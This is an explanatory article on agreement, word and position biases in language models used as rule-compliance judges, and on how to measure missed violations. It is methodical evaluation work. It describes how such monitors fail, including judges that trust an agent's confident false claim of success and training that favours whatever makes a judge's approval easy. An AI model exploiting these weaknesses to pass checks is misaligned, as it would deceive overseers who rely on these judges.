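# Agreement and position biases in language models that judge text against a written rule

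## What the judge is asked, and how its answers can be biased

A language model acts as a judge when someone gives it a written rule and a text and asks whether the text complies with the rule or violates it. The judging is zero-shot if the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples and the model has not been trained for the task. AI developers rely on such judges because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies. The verdict should depend only on the rule and the text, but it also depends on how the question is worded. A given wording can push verdicts in one direction, and errors in one direction do not average out over a large batch.

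Suppose a company runs a health chatbot under the rule "Do not give individual medical dosing advice." A user writes that she weighs 60 kilos, that one ibuprofen tablet hasn't relieved her back pain, and asks if she can take another. The chatbot replies that two tablets are fine for an adult of her weight, and that she should ask a pharmacist if she has kidney trouble. The judge's prompt contains the rule, the request and the reply, and ends with "Does the reply comply with the rule? Answer only Yes or No."

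A strict reader would say that the reply took her weight and named an amount, which the rule forbids. A more relaxed reader would say that it repeated the packet leaflet and referred her to a pharmacist. In close calls like this, small features of the prompt can decide the verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. A user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the reply called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, found a violation when the prompt contained only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it contained the full list of 57 rules.

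### Four forms of the question

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort judging prompts into four types. For the ibuprofen reply they would look roughly like this:

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no on one text | Does the reply comply with the rule? | Yes or No |
| Labelled verdicts | Which is correct? (A) The reply complies. (B) The reply violates the rule. | A or B |
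| Graded scale | How well does the reply conform to the rule, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best)? | A number |
| Comparison | Which of these two replies follows the rule better, (A) or (B)? | A or B |

A yes/no question asks the judge to affirm or deny a single claim. Labelled verdicts state both possibilities, so the judge has no single claim to agree with, but one verdict must be listed first. Either form can also allow a third answer. Liao and colleagues let their judges answer "unsure" and counted it as half a violation.

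A graded scale leaves the pass-or-fail decision to whoever picks the cut-off. In *Reflect* (2026), by Bell, Zhang and colleagues, a model scores its own draft from 1 to 5 on each written principle and rewrites the draft if any score falls below 3. Raising that threshold to 4 would make the system stricter without changing the judge.

Unlike the other question formats, a comparison doesn't show whether either reply follows the rule, because one reply can win even when both break it. Gu and colleagues note that some comparison prompts add the options "both good" and "both bad", which recover part of the missing information.

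### Where developers use such judges

In an early and influential use of a language model as a judge in training, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the people who would normally label which of two chatbot replies is less harmful with a language model, called the feedback model. For each comparison, the feedback model read a conversation, one principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and two candidate replies marked (A) and (B). The prompt ended with "The answer is:". The researchers rescaled the probabilities that the model gave to the two options so that they added up to one, and used them as targets for a second model, the preference model, whose scores then guided the training of the assistant. They produced 182,831 comparisons with this method. The prompts included worked examples, so the judging was not strictly zero-shot.

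More recent training often asks the judge about one text at a time. Liao and colleagues say the usual pipeline samples single rules from a longer document and combines the separate verdicts into a reward. For example, in *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) wanted a model's description of its own policy to match how it responds. They showed a stated rule, a request and a response to eight "jurors" (the same model under eight different ethical instructions) and asked "Is the response compliant?" The main part of the reward was the share of jurors that answered "Yes".

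Their prompt instructs the jurors to answer "No" also when the rule has nothing to do with the request, so a bread recipe gets a "No" on a rule about medical dosing. This suits their purpose, since an irrelevant rule doesn't help predict the model's behaviour, but it means the share of "No" answers can't be read as a violation rate. The clause also didn't catch every irrelevant rule. In one example, the request was to draft a policy that gives an AI assistant final say over a company's priorities. After training, the model's stated rule named human control over AI as its topic but then prohibited things like credit-card hacking and descriptions of suicide methods. The model drafted the policy, and all eight jurors voted "Yes". That may be correct by the letter of the rule, but it shows how training against a judge favours whatever makes approval easy, and this happens sooner when the judge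 already leans toward approval.

Outside training, developers use the same kind of question to grade answers against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and to filter content against a policy. Liao and colleagues cite recent systems such as AdvancedIF, which uses rubrics to grade how well models follow instructions, and DynaGuard, a guardian model that checks conversations against policies its users write. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers also use judges to estimate the share of a model's responses that violate a policy, and how that estimate informs the decision to release the model. A constant bias makes a published violation rate inaccurate, although the same bias can leave a training reward usable if it affects all candidate replies equally.

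### From an answer to a verdict

The simplest way to get the verdict is to have the judge write a word and read it. Models usually follow this format. When Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models to reply with just "Yes" or "No", 99.4% of about 153,000 responses contained only that word. But the word doesn't show how close the model was to giving the other answer. Software also commonly samples the word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer can change from one run to the next. Liao and colleagues repeated every call five times for this reason.

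The alternative is to look at the probabilities themselves. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Let p(yes) and p(no) be the probabilities of the two answer tokens. The log-odds of "yes" are

L = ln( p(yes) / p(no) ) = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

L is zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when "yes" is more likely, and negative when "no" is more likely. If p(yes) = 0.60 and p(no) = 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, then L = ln(0.60/0.30) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one gives 0.67 for "yes", which can also be computed from L as 1 / (1 + e^−L). If the prompt asks whether the reply *violates* the rule, "yes" means that it doesn't comply, so the log-odds of "complies" are −L.

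Log-odds are useful here because a bias often looks like a constant added to them. If a bias adds 0.5 in favour of "yes", the judge's verdict changes from "no" to "yes" for a text at −0.3 but stays "no" for a text at −3. The shift is visible in the log-odds for both texts, even though only one written answer changes.

This method has two limitations. Some commercial models do not expose token probabilities, and the nearest substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Also, if the judge reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually commits it to one side, so the final token probabilities are close to 0 or 100 percent even when the case is hard. Bai and colleagues had this problem when they asked the feedback model to think step by step. They forced its probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent, which gave better results in training, but the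 adjusted probabilities are a poor measure of the model's doubt.

### Acquiescence in surveys

Survey researchers have long known about acquiescence, which Krosnick (1999), in the review *Survey Research*, defines as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content." The clearest evidence comes from pairs of opposite statements. People who answer by content alone should agree with "I enjoy socializing" exactly when they disagree with "I don't enjoy socializing". Averaged over ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick estimates the average effect at about 10%, based on these and similar comparisons.

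He finds comparable effects in yes/no questions, though that format may bring out the tendency to acquiesce less. People who acquiesce on one set of agree/disagree questions tend to do so on another (an average correlation of 0.34), and the link is weaker for yes/no questions (0.16). His preferred explanation is that people save effort. They look first for reasons to agree, and some tire before they reach the reasons against. Politeness toward the interviewer may add to the effect.

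The definition also applies to language models, because it describes only behaviour. Tiredness and courtesy do not obviously apply, and neither does the 10% figure, so these findings don't predict how models will behave. Braun looked for the same effect in models and concluded that in English they lean toward "no" instead.

### Four things that pass for "yes bias"

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a batch of replies and a careful human check finds that 65% comply. The term "yes bias" could describe this gap, but it covers at least four different things.

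Any of four tendencies can make a judge lenient, meaning that it passes more texts than truly comply. The judge may tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, which is acquiescence bias in the strict sense. It may favour the word "yes" regardless of what "yes" means in the prompt; this is word bias, which can also favour "no". It may favour the option listed first, such as "Yes" in "Yes or No", which is position bias. Or it may apply a low threshold for compliance and pass doubtful replies however the question is phrased.

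The low bar differs from the rest in the polarity of the question, meaning whether it asks if the text complies or if it violates. Suppose the content of the ibuprofen reply alone puts the log-odds of "complies" at −0.3, a narrow violation, and the judge has a pull of 0.5 toward agreement. Asked "Does the reply comply?", the judge reaches −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 and answers "Yes", so the reply passes. Asked "Does the reply violate the rule?", it starts with log-odds of +0.3 for "violates", reaches 0.8 and again answers "Yes", so the reply fails. The same pull makes the judge lenient under the first question and severe under the second. A bread recipe at +3 would pass under both (3.5 in favour of "Yes" to the first question, 2.5 in favour of "No" to the second), so the pull changes only close verdicts.

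| The judge's pull | "Does it comply? Yes or No" | "Does it violate? Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|
| Toward agreeing with the proposition | Too lenient | Too severe |
| Toward the word "yes" | Too lenient | Too severe |
| Toward the first option | Too lenient | Too severe |
| Toward passing the text | Too lenient | Too lenient |

The first three rows are identical, so asking both ways can expose a tendency to answer "yes" but cannot show which of the three is causing it. A fix for one may have no effect on the others.

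Braun's experiment shows how hard it is to separate a preference for a word from a preference for disagreeing. He put the same legal questions to each model in several wordings: a neutral one ("Valid" or "Void"), a plain yes/no, "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In the last of these, "no" means "valid", so a model that favors the word "no" should answer differently from one that tends to disagree. Braun interprets the results as a preference for the word, but his counts can also be read another way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the first option (the equivalent of "valid") 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral English wording, but answered "no" to the "disagree" wording only 1,476 times. A simple preference for "no" should have raised that number above 2,129. The other four models moved the same way. The rewordings all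 produced fewer verdicts for the first option than the neutral prompt did, which fits a tendency to reject the proposition at least as well as a preference for a word.

A judge can also be lenient by saying "no" too readily. Liao and colleagues always asked whether a response violates the rules, so "no" was the lenient answer in their experiments. All six of their judges found fewer violations of most rules when the rules appeared in a long list than when each appeared alone. The study compared these verdicts with the same judge's single-rule verdicts, not with human labels, so it shows a shift toward leniency but not which verdict was right.

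### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Deciding whether a judge is lenient takes reference labels, usually from people who have read the texts with care. Each text then falls into one of four groups. With "positive" meaning "complies", let TP be the number of complying texts that the judge passes, FN the complying texts that it fails, TN the violating texts that it catches, and FP the violating texts that it passes. Then

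sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly complying texts that the judge passes

specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of truly violating texts that the judge catches

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that does systematically worse than chance. Many safety papers treat a violation, rather than compliance, as the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change J.

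Collot and colleagues use an example of 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations, to argue for J over plain accuracy. When their figures are converted to the convention used here, the first judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.76, for a J of 0.61, and the second has 0.92 and 0.57, for a J of 0.49. Yet the second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most of the responses comply and it passes more of the compliant ones. A judge that always answered "complies" would have a higher accuracy than either, 91.7%, but a J of 0.

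A bias toward answering "yes" raises sensitivity and lowers specificity when the question is "Does it comply?", and does the reverse when the question is "Does it violate?" This bias may not show up in J alone. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 has the same J, 0.55, as a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, but the first lets through 40% of violations and the second lets through 5%.

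## Measuring missed violations with labelled examples

Measuring how many violations a judge misses requires running it on texts that people have already labelled. Most of the work is collecting enough violations, because a random sample of a well-behaved chatbot's replies contains few of them.

### Building the test set

The labels should come from people who read the same rule as the judge and don't see its verdicts. If only one person labels each text, there is no way to tell a hard case from a careless label, so careful projects use several. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three annotators independently label each of 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer. They kept unanimous labels, and when the annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers went through the recording together and decided the label. The whole process, including a further check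 of the hardest cases, took about 800 hours.

The ibuprofen reply is the kind of text that careful readers disagree about. Such texts belong in the test set because real batches contain them. The tester should report results on them separately, though, because a judge that gets one "wrong" may simply have agreed with a different reader. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares each human rater with the rounded average of the other two, using two sets of chatbot replies with three ratings each. Where the raters disagreed, a single rater matched that average only 34% of the time in one set and 42% in the other.

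The tester can search for violations to include in the test set. Sensitivity depends only on the complying texts and specificity only on the violating ones, so half the test set can be violations even if they make up 5% of real traffic. But using the judge under test to find violations inflates its measured specificity. If people label only the texts that the judge rejected, every violation they find is one it caught, so its measured specificity is 1.

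The kinds of violation in a test set matter as much as their number. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark quiz answers against reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the under-specified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Its specificity would be 92% on a test set with nine wrong names for every under-specified answer, and 66% on an even mix. A single figure is therefore of little use unless the tester also gives the figure for each kind of violation.

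Minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in an edit that breaks the rule, help to show what a judge responds to. For the dosing rule, one version of the reply could end with "the packet gives the adult dose, and a pharmacist can advise you" and the other with "at your weight, two tablets are fine". Topic, tone and length stay nearly the same, so if the judge passes the first and fails the second, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

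If the judge passes both the complying and the violating version, comparing their log-odds of "complies" shows why it missed the violation. Suppose the complying version is at 3.0. If the violating version is at 0.8, the edit lowered the log-odds substantially, but the threshold for compliance is too low. If the violating version is at 2.9, the edit barely changed the log-odds, and moving the threshold won't help.

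Texts written for a test can be too easy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled science answers from prepared sentences so that the correct verdicts were fixed in advance. Judges made almost no errors on an earlier version of the set, so Zhu had to make it harder. It is safer to also include real violations and report the two groups separately.

### How many violating texts are enough

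If the test set contains n violating texts and the judge catches a share s of them, the standard error of the specificity is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a specificity of 0.25 and an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, this gives

n = 0.25 × 0.75 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 288

or about 290 violating texts. A specificity of 0.5 needs the most, about 385, and one of 0.9 needs about 140. An interval twice as wide needs a quarter as many texts. The example from Collot and colleagues in the previous section had 83 violations, which puts an interval of about 9 points either side of the first judge's specificity of 0.76.

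If 7.5% of texts break the rule, finding 290 violations in a random sample means labelling nearly 3,900 texts. The practical reason to search for violations or write them is to reduce this labelling.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Ten replies to the same request, or ten edits made from one template, tend to produce the same error ten times. Zhu measured one error rate on roughly 810 verdicts, for which the formula gives a 95% interval about 4 points wide. But the verdicts came from only 13 questions, and the errors were concentrated in a few of them. When Zhu resampled whole questions to account for this, the interval was 10 points wide. So 290 is a minimum, and a test set should draw on many different requests.

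### How high accuracy hides missed violations

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 passes nearly every complying text but also three out of four violations, which gives it a Youden's J of 0.21. The table shows such a judge's verdicts on 1,000 texts from two chatbots, with counts rounded to whole texts.

| | 92.5% truly comply | 60% truly comply |
|---|---|---|
| Complying texts passed | 888 | 576 |
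| Complying texts failed | 37 | 24 |
| Violations caught | 19 | 100 |
| Violations passed | 56 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Reported compliance | 94.4% | 87.6% |

On the first chatbot, the judge reports a compliance rate within two points of the true rate. Its accuracy is above 90%, but a judge that passed every text would score 92.5%. Of the 56 texts the judge flags, 37 comply with the rule, so anyone reviewing the flagged texts would mostly find false alarms and might conclude that the judge is too strict.

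The judge is equally unreliable on the second chatbot, but the fault is easier to see because that chatbot commits more violations. True compliance is 32.5 points lower than for the first chatbot, yet reported compliance is less than 7 points lower. A developer who validated the judge on the first chatbot and then used it to monitor the second would greatly underestimate the drop in compliance.

### Studies in which judges pass too much

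The error rates in this example are close to those in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged every piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid". Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judging prompt contained one worked example.

Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so missing most of them lowered overall accuracy only slightly, as in the first column of the table. The published counts add up to 453 invalid comments, which would give the share caught a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the errors were independent. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, which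 limits how many a vote among them could catch.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. Its J of 0.37 is well above the 0.21 of a judge that recognises 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones, but the difference may only reflect a stricter threshold. If each judge's log-odds follow bell curves of the same width for valid and invalid comments, the distance between the two averages measures how well the judge tells them apart, wherever it sets its threshold. That distance is 1.08 standard deviations for the judge with a J of 0.21 and 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

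The same calculation shows that leniency explains only part of the 0.96/0.25 judge's errors. With the threshold midway between the two averages, the judge would still get about 30% of each group wrong.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, some much newer, on recordings of computer-using agents. The judges were vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Each saw the last five screenshots with the agent's written reasoning and actions, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The agent had failed in 57% of the recordings.

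Across all judges, wrongful passes outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one. The test set contained more failures than successes, which gave the judges more chances to wrongly pass something, and the ratio of the two error rates is closer to 2.3 to one. The best judges were nearly balanced. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.89. At the other end, Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model from Alibaba, recognised 99.8% of the successes but caught only 46% of the failures.

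The gap widened on a hard subset of 284 recordings, most of them cases where the annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to about 0.70 on both measures on this subset, while Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5% of the failures.

Zhu's study removes most of the doubt about human labels. Each of its 15 science questions came with a checklist of ten points, and each answer contained a random selection of them. In place of a missing point, the answer usually had a sentence on the same subject that asserted something else. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, accepted 10.4% of the missing points (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected only 0.1% of those present. In one answer about refrigerators, it accepted a point about an expansion valve although the answer never mentioned a valve.

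The errors were also concentrated, with five of the 130 checklist points accounting for 25 of the 85. A developer seeing this pattern would do better to rewrite those five points than to adjust the whole judge. The study is limited because it tested only one judge, could not parse 30 of the 210 outputs, and used answers that contained the correct points word for word, which probably made the task easier than real rule-checking.

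### A study in which the direction varies

Rao and Callison-Burch ran three inexpensive models from 2026 on two sets of yes/no criteria with human labels. One set was for checking whether students' chemistry answers made particular points, and the other was for checking chatbot replies to health questions. The last column gives the offset, which is the share of criteria the model marked as met minus the share people marked as met.

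| Judge and task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Offset (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, chemistry | 0.83 | 0.70 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, chemistry | 0.74 | 0.79 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chemistry | 0.86 | 0.70 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, health | 0.60 | 0.83 | −13.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, health | 0.81 | 0.78 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, health | 0.77 | 0.76 | −1.5 |

The offsets differ in sign. Luna was slightly lenient on chemistry and markedly severe on health, where it failed 40% of the replies that met the criterion. No judge has a specificity near 0.25.

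The direction of a judge's errors can also change between criteria within one task. The clearest case is Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of writing an answer. On one set of dialogue replies, it wrongly passed 17 on whether they were understandable and wrongly failed 16 on whether they used a given fact. These errors cancelled out, so its overall pass rate was close to the human one.

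On graded scales, by contrast, the three language models scored texts lower on average than the human raters did in six of seven datasets. This happened both when the models judged one criterion at a time, the study's main mode, and when they read the whole rubric at once. Liao and colleagues had found that a long list of rules made judges more lenient, but they used up to 57 rules, while these rubrics averaged between two and ten criteria per text.

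Taken together, the studies suggest that leniency is not a fixed trait of a model. A simple way to compare them is to divide the rate of wrongful passes by the sum of the two error rates:

w = (1 − specificity) / ( (1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity) )

A w of 0.5 means that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a w of 0.99 on Zhu's checklists, but it was one of the few strict judges on the computer recordings, with a w of 0.40. Its sensitivity there was 0.81 and its specificity was 0.87.

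Thakur and colleagues estimated essentially the same quantity for older judges. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, and they estimated how often it guesses "correct". If the assumption holds, the probability of giving the right verdict equals J, and the probability of guessing "correct" equals w. For most of their judges, w was well above 0.5, including GPT-4 at 0.69, but it was 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. They also report that the judges closest to human opinion made more wrongful rejections than wrongful passes. This is compatible with a tendency to guess "correct", because when most answers are correct, even a low rate of wrongful rejection can produce the larger number of errors.

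### What could explain the difference

Task difficulty probably explains part of this leniency. In the programming study, a judge had to work out what the student's code did and whether the suggested repair would fix it before it could reject a comment, but it could pass the comment just by finding nothing wrong. A judge that works this way will look lenient on tasks where faults are hard to find.

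By the same logic, a judge that overlooks things should be too severe when the rule requires the text to *contain* something. The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was severe on the chemistry checklist, but Luna and DeepSeek tended to pass answers, and Zhu's judge accepted points that the answers never made.

A second possibility is that judges believe what a text says about itself. An agent's record often ends with a claim that the task is done. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions from the prompt, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same judge ran twice with some randomness. They conclude that the judges rely on the agent's account, so a confident false claim fools them. This is plausible, but removing the reasoning while keeping the actions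 changed accuracy by only 1.8 points, and neither test measured the effect of the closing claim alone.

A chatbot reply can contain the same kind of claim, for instance if it names a dose and then ends with "This is general information, not medical advice". A tester can check for this effect with two replies that differ only in that sentence, since the correct verdict is the same for both.

Judges and human raters may also apply different unwritten standards. Human graders learn what counts as "good enough" from training, examples and each other, while the judge sees only the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this as one reason for the low scores on graded scales, though they proposed it after seeing the errors. Their tests of Jev offer more direct evidence. When they added a fixed instruction that defined "met" and "unmet", Jev's rate of wrongful passes on the chemistry answers fell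 from 61% to 35%, and its rate of wrongful failures stayed near 10%. The same instruction barely changed the rate of wrongful passes on the health replies. Some apparent leniency therefore comes from a vague question, and a clearer rule can remove it without any change to the judge.

Errors in the human labels matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a perfect judge checks 1,000 texts, 75 of which are violations, and the raters mislabel 2% of the complying texts as violations. The group labelled "violating" then contains 75 real violations and about 18 complying texts. The judge correctly passes those 18, so its measured specificity drops from 1 to 0.80. With 400 real violations, the same 2% would lower it only to 0.97. Label noise could make the programming judges look worse than they were, but it can't account for most of the result, because a perfect judge would score 0.25 only if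 three out of four "invalid" labels were wrong. The "invalid" comments that all 14 judges passed are the most worth having a person check again.

### Why leniency does not prove acquiescence

Jain and colleagues call the pattern they found "agreeableness" and define it as high sensitivity with low specificity. Acquiescence bias would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for the word "valid", a preference for the option printed first (the prompt listed "valid" before "invalid"), a low threshold for answering "valid", or difficulty finding mistakes in code. The prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which might have encouraged deference even though the prompt warned that the feedback could be invalid.

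Zhu's judge also had to answer "yes" to credit a point, so agreeing meant passing. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, however, the judges became more lenient by saying "no" more often, which a general tendency to agree can't explain.

Jain and colleagues did not also ask whether each comment was *invalid*, so their results can't separate a tendency to agree from a low threshold for calling a comment valid or from difficulty finding the mistakes.

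## Asking the question both ways to find a pull toward yes or no

A tester can check whether a judge leans toward "yes" without labelling any texts. The tester gives the judge each text twice, asking once "Does the reply comply with the rule?" and once "Does the reply violate the rule?" A judge that goes by content alone answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If it gives the same answer to both, something besides the content has influenced at least one answer.

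### Two formulas

Let p+ be the probability that the judge answers "yes" to the compliance question, and p− the probability that it answers "no" to the violation question. Both are pass rates, so they should be equal. Their sum and difference give

z = p+ + p− − 1, the lean toward passing texts

b = p+ − p−, the pull toward "yes"

Both run from −1 to 1, and a negative b is a pull toward "no".

Suppose the judge passes 80% of a batch under the compliance question and 50% under the violation question. Then z = 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30 and b = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The average pass rate is (1 + z)/2, or 65%, and each wording shifts the pass rate from that average by b/2, or 15 points. A z of 0.30 is correct if 65% of the replies comply, so a positive z doesn't prove that the judge is lenient.

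The pairs of answers show where b comes from. With 200 replies, the same judge might produce these counts:

| | "No" to "violate?" | "Yes" to "violate?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "comply?" | 90 | 70 |
| "No" to "comply?" | 10 | 30 |

The judge contradicted itself on 80 of the 200 replies, answering "yes" twice on 70 and "no" twice on 10, so b is (70 − 10)/200, or 0.30. The standard error of b is √((c − b²)/n), where c is the share of replies on which the judge contradicted itself (here 0.40) and n is the number of replies. This gives a standard error of 0.039 and a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.38. A tester should report c along with b, because b would be zero if the judge contradicted itself just as often but split evenly, with "yes" twice on 40 replies and "no" twice on 40. The survey respondents in Krosnick's review had a b of 0.12 (22% agreed twice and 10% disagreed twice).

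For a judge that exposes token probabilities, the tester can measure the pull on one text. Let L+ be the log-odds of "yes" to the compliance question and L− the log-odds of "yes" to the violation question. If the pull adds the same amount to each, then

pull toward "yes" = (L+ + L−)/2

log-odds of "complies" from content = (L+ − L−)/2

The ibuprofen reply's log-odds of 0.2 and 0.8 give the pull of 0.5 and the content value of −0.3. In probabilities, that pull produces a b of 0.24 on the ibuprofen reply but only 0.05 on a bread recipe with a content value of +3. The same judge will therefore have a larger b on a batch full of close calls, which makes values of b from different batches hard to compare.

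Finding the cause of the pull takes changes to the order and the labels as well.

### When the questions are not true opposites

The test assumes that every text either complies or violates. But a reasonable judge might answer "no" to both questions about the bread recipe and the rule against dosing advice, since the recipe doesn't break the rule and the rule doesn't apply to it. If one text in ten is like this, b drops by 0.10 even without bias. The juror prompt that Pres and colleagues used would have this effect by design, because it calls for "No" when a rule is irrelevant. Adding the same sentence to both prompts, such as "A reply to which the rule does not apply complies," fixes the problem.

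The test also assumes that the judge understands both questions. Suppose a judge has no pull toward either word but answers a share m of the violation questions, picked at random, as if they asked about compliance. Then

b = m(2p+ − 1)

With p+ = 0.80 and m = 0.5, this gives p− = 0.50 and b = 0.30, as in the worked case. Here the sign of b depends only on whether the judge passes more or less than half of the texts.

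A modest labelled set can distinguish misreading from a pull. If the judge misreads a fraction m of the violation questions, Youden's J on those questions is multiplied by (1 − 2m), so J falls to zero when the judge misreads half of them and turns negative beyond that. A pull toward "yes" moves the judge's threshold, which usually lowers J much less.

Recent models may still misread negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were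 more confident in it.

These questions are odd, and a model may read the "not" as a mistake. Their answers are also names rather than yes or no. Still, "Does the reply violate the rule?" looks safer than "Does the reply not comply with the rule?", because it uses an ordinary verb and doesn't need a "not".

### Braun's experiment

Braun ran the most direct study of acquiescence in models. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o on 7,595 questions from nine tasks on legal texts. Seven tasks were in English and asked, for example, whether a sentence defines a term, whether a clause caps liability or whether evidence is hearsay. The German and Polish tasks asked about void or abusive contract clauses.

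Each question came in a fifth wording, "Don't you agree that…", in addition to the four described earlier (neutral, plain yes/no, "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree"). Braun expected acquiescence to raise the number of answers equivalent to the first option, A. In English he found the reverse, with the plain yes/no question producing between 31% and 203% more "no" answers than the neutral wording produced B answers. "Do you agree" gave similar results, and "Don't you agree" weakened the effect without removing it.

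For "Do you disagree", "no" answers again exceeded the neutral count of B in four of the five models, so Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" itself. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's comparison for "Do you disagree" uses the wrong neutral answer. Answering "no" to that question accepts the proposition, so the matching neutral answer is A, as in the GPT-4o counts given earlier. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times. Braun reports this as 190% more than its 479 choices of B, but it is 52% fewer than its 2,915 choices of A.

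The neutral prompt is also a poor baseline. It always listed option A first, and across the English tasks the models chose A in 52% to 88% of cases, although it was correct in only about half. Mistral, for example, answered "Cap" for every liability clause, when only half of them contained a cap. Some of the rise in "no" answers therefore corrects the models' overuse of A. On the plain yes/no question, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma still answered "yes" 59% and 71% of the time, which is hard to describe as a bias toward "no".

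"Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" form a flip pair, so the formulas apply without a neutral baseline. Here p+ is the share of "yes" answers to "agree" and p− is the share of "no" answers to "disagree". Braun did not make this calculation, and the values below are arithmetic on his published counts.

| Model | p+ (English) | p− (English) | z (English) | b (English) | b (German) | b (Polish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
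| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.41 | +0.08 | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.37 | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.75 | 0.47 | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.54 | +0.30 | +0.34 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

In English, the four open models have a pull toward "yes" and GPT-4o has almost none. "No" was still a common answer to the plain question, probably because Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o often rejected what it proposed. Their z values are negative, which means they accepted the proposition less often than it was true.

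A failure to process "disagree" could also produce these values, and the definitions task provides clear evidence of it. Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes", meaning that it disagreed that the sentence was a definition, for 56% of the true definitions and only 22% of the other sentences. The figures were 97% and 67% for Mistral, and 76% and 36% for Gemma. All three gave the opposite of the correct answer more often than not. Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to over 98% of both kinds of sentence.

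Without the definitions task, b in English is +0.20, +0.07, +0.11, +0.14 and −0.02, in the order of the table, so the pull is weaker but doesn't disappear. Random misreading also can't produce a positive b when p+ is below one half, as it is for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, although misreading confined to certain sentences could. The clearest case is Gemma on the liability clauses, where it distinguished capped from uncapped clauses equally well under both wordings (J = 0.77) but still had a b of +0.14.

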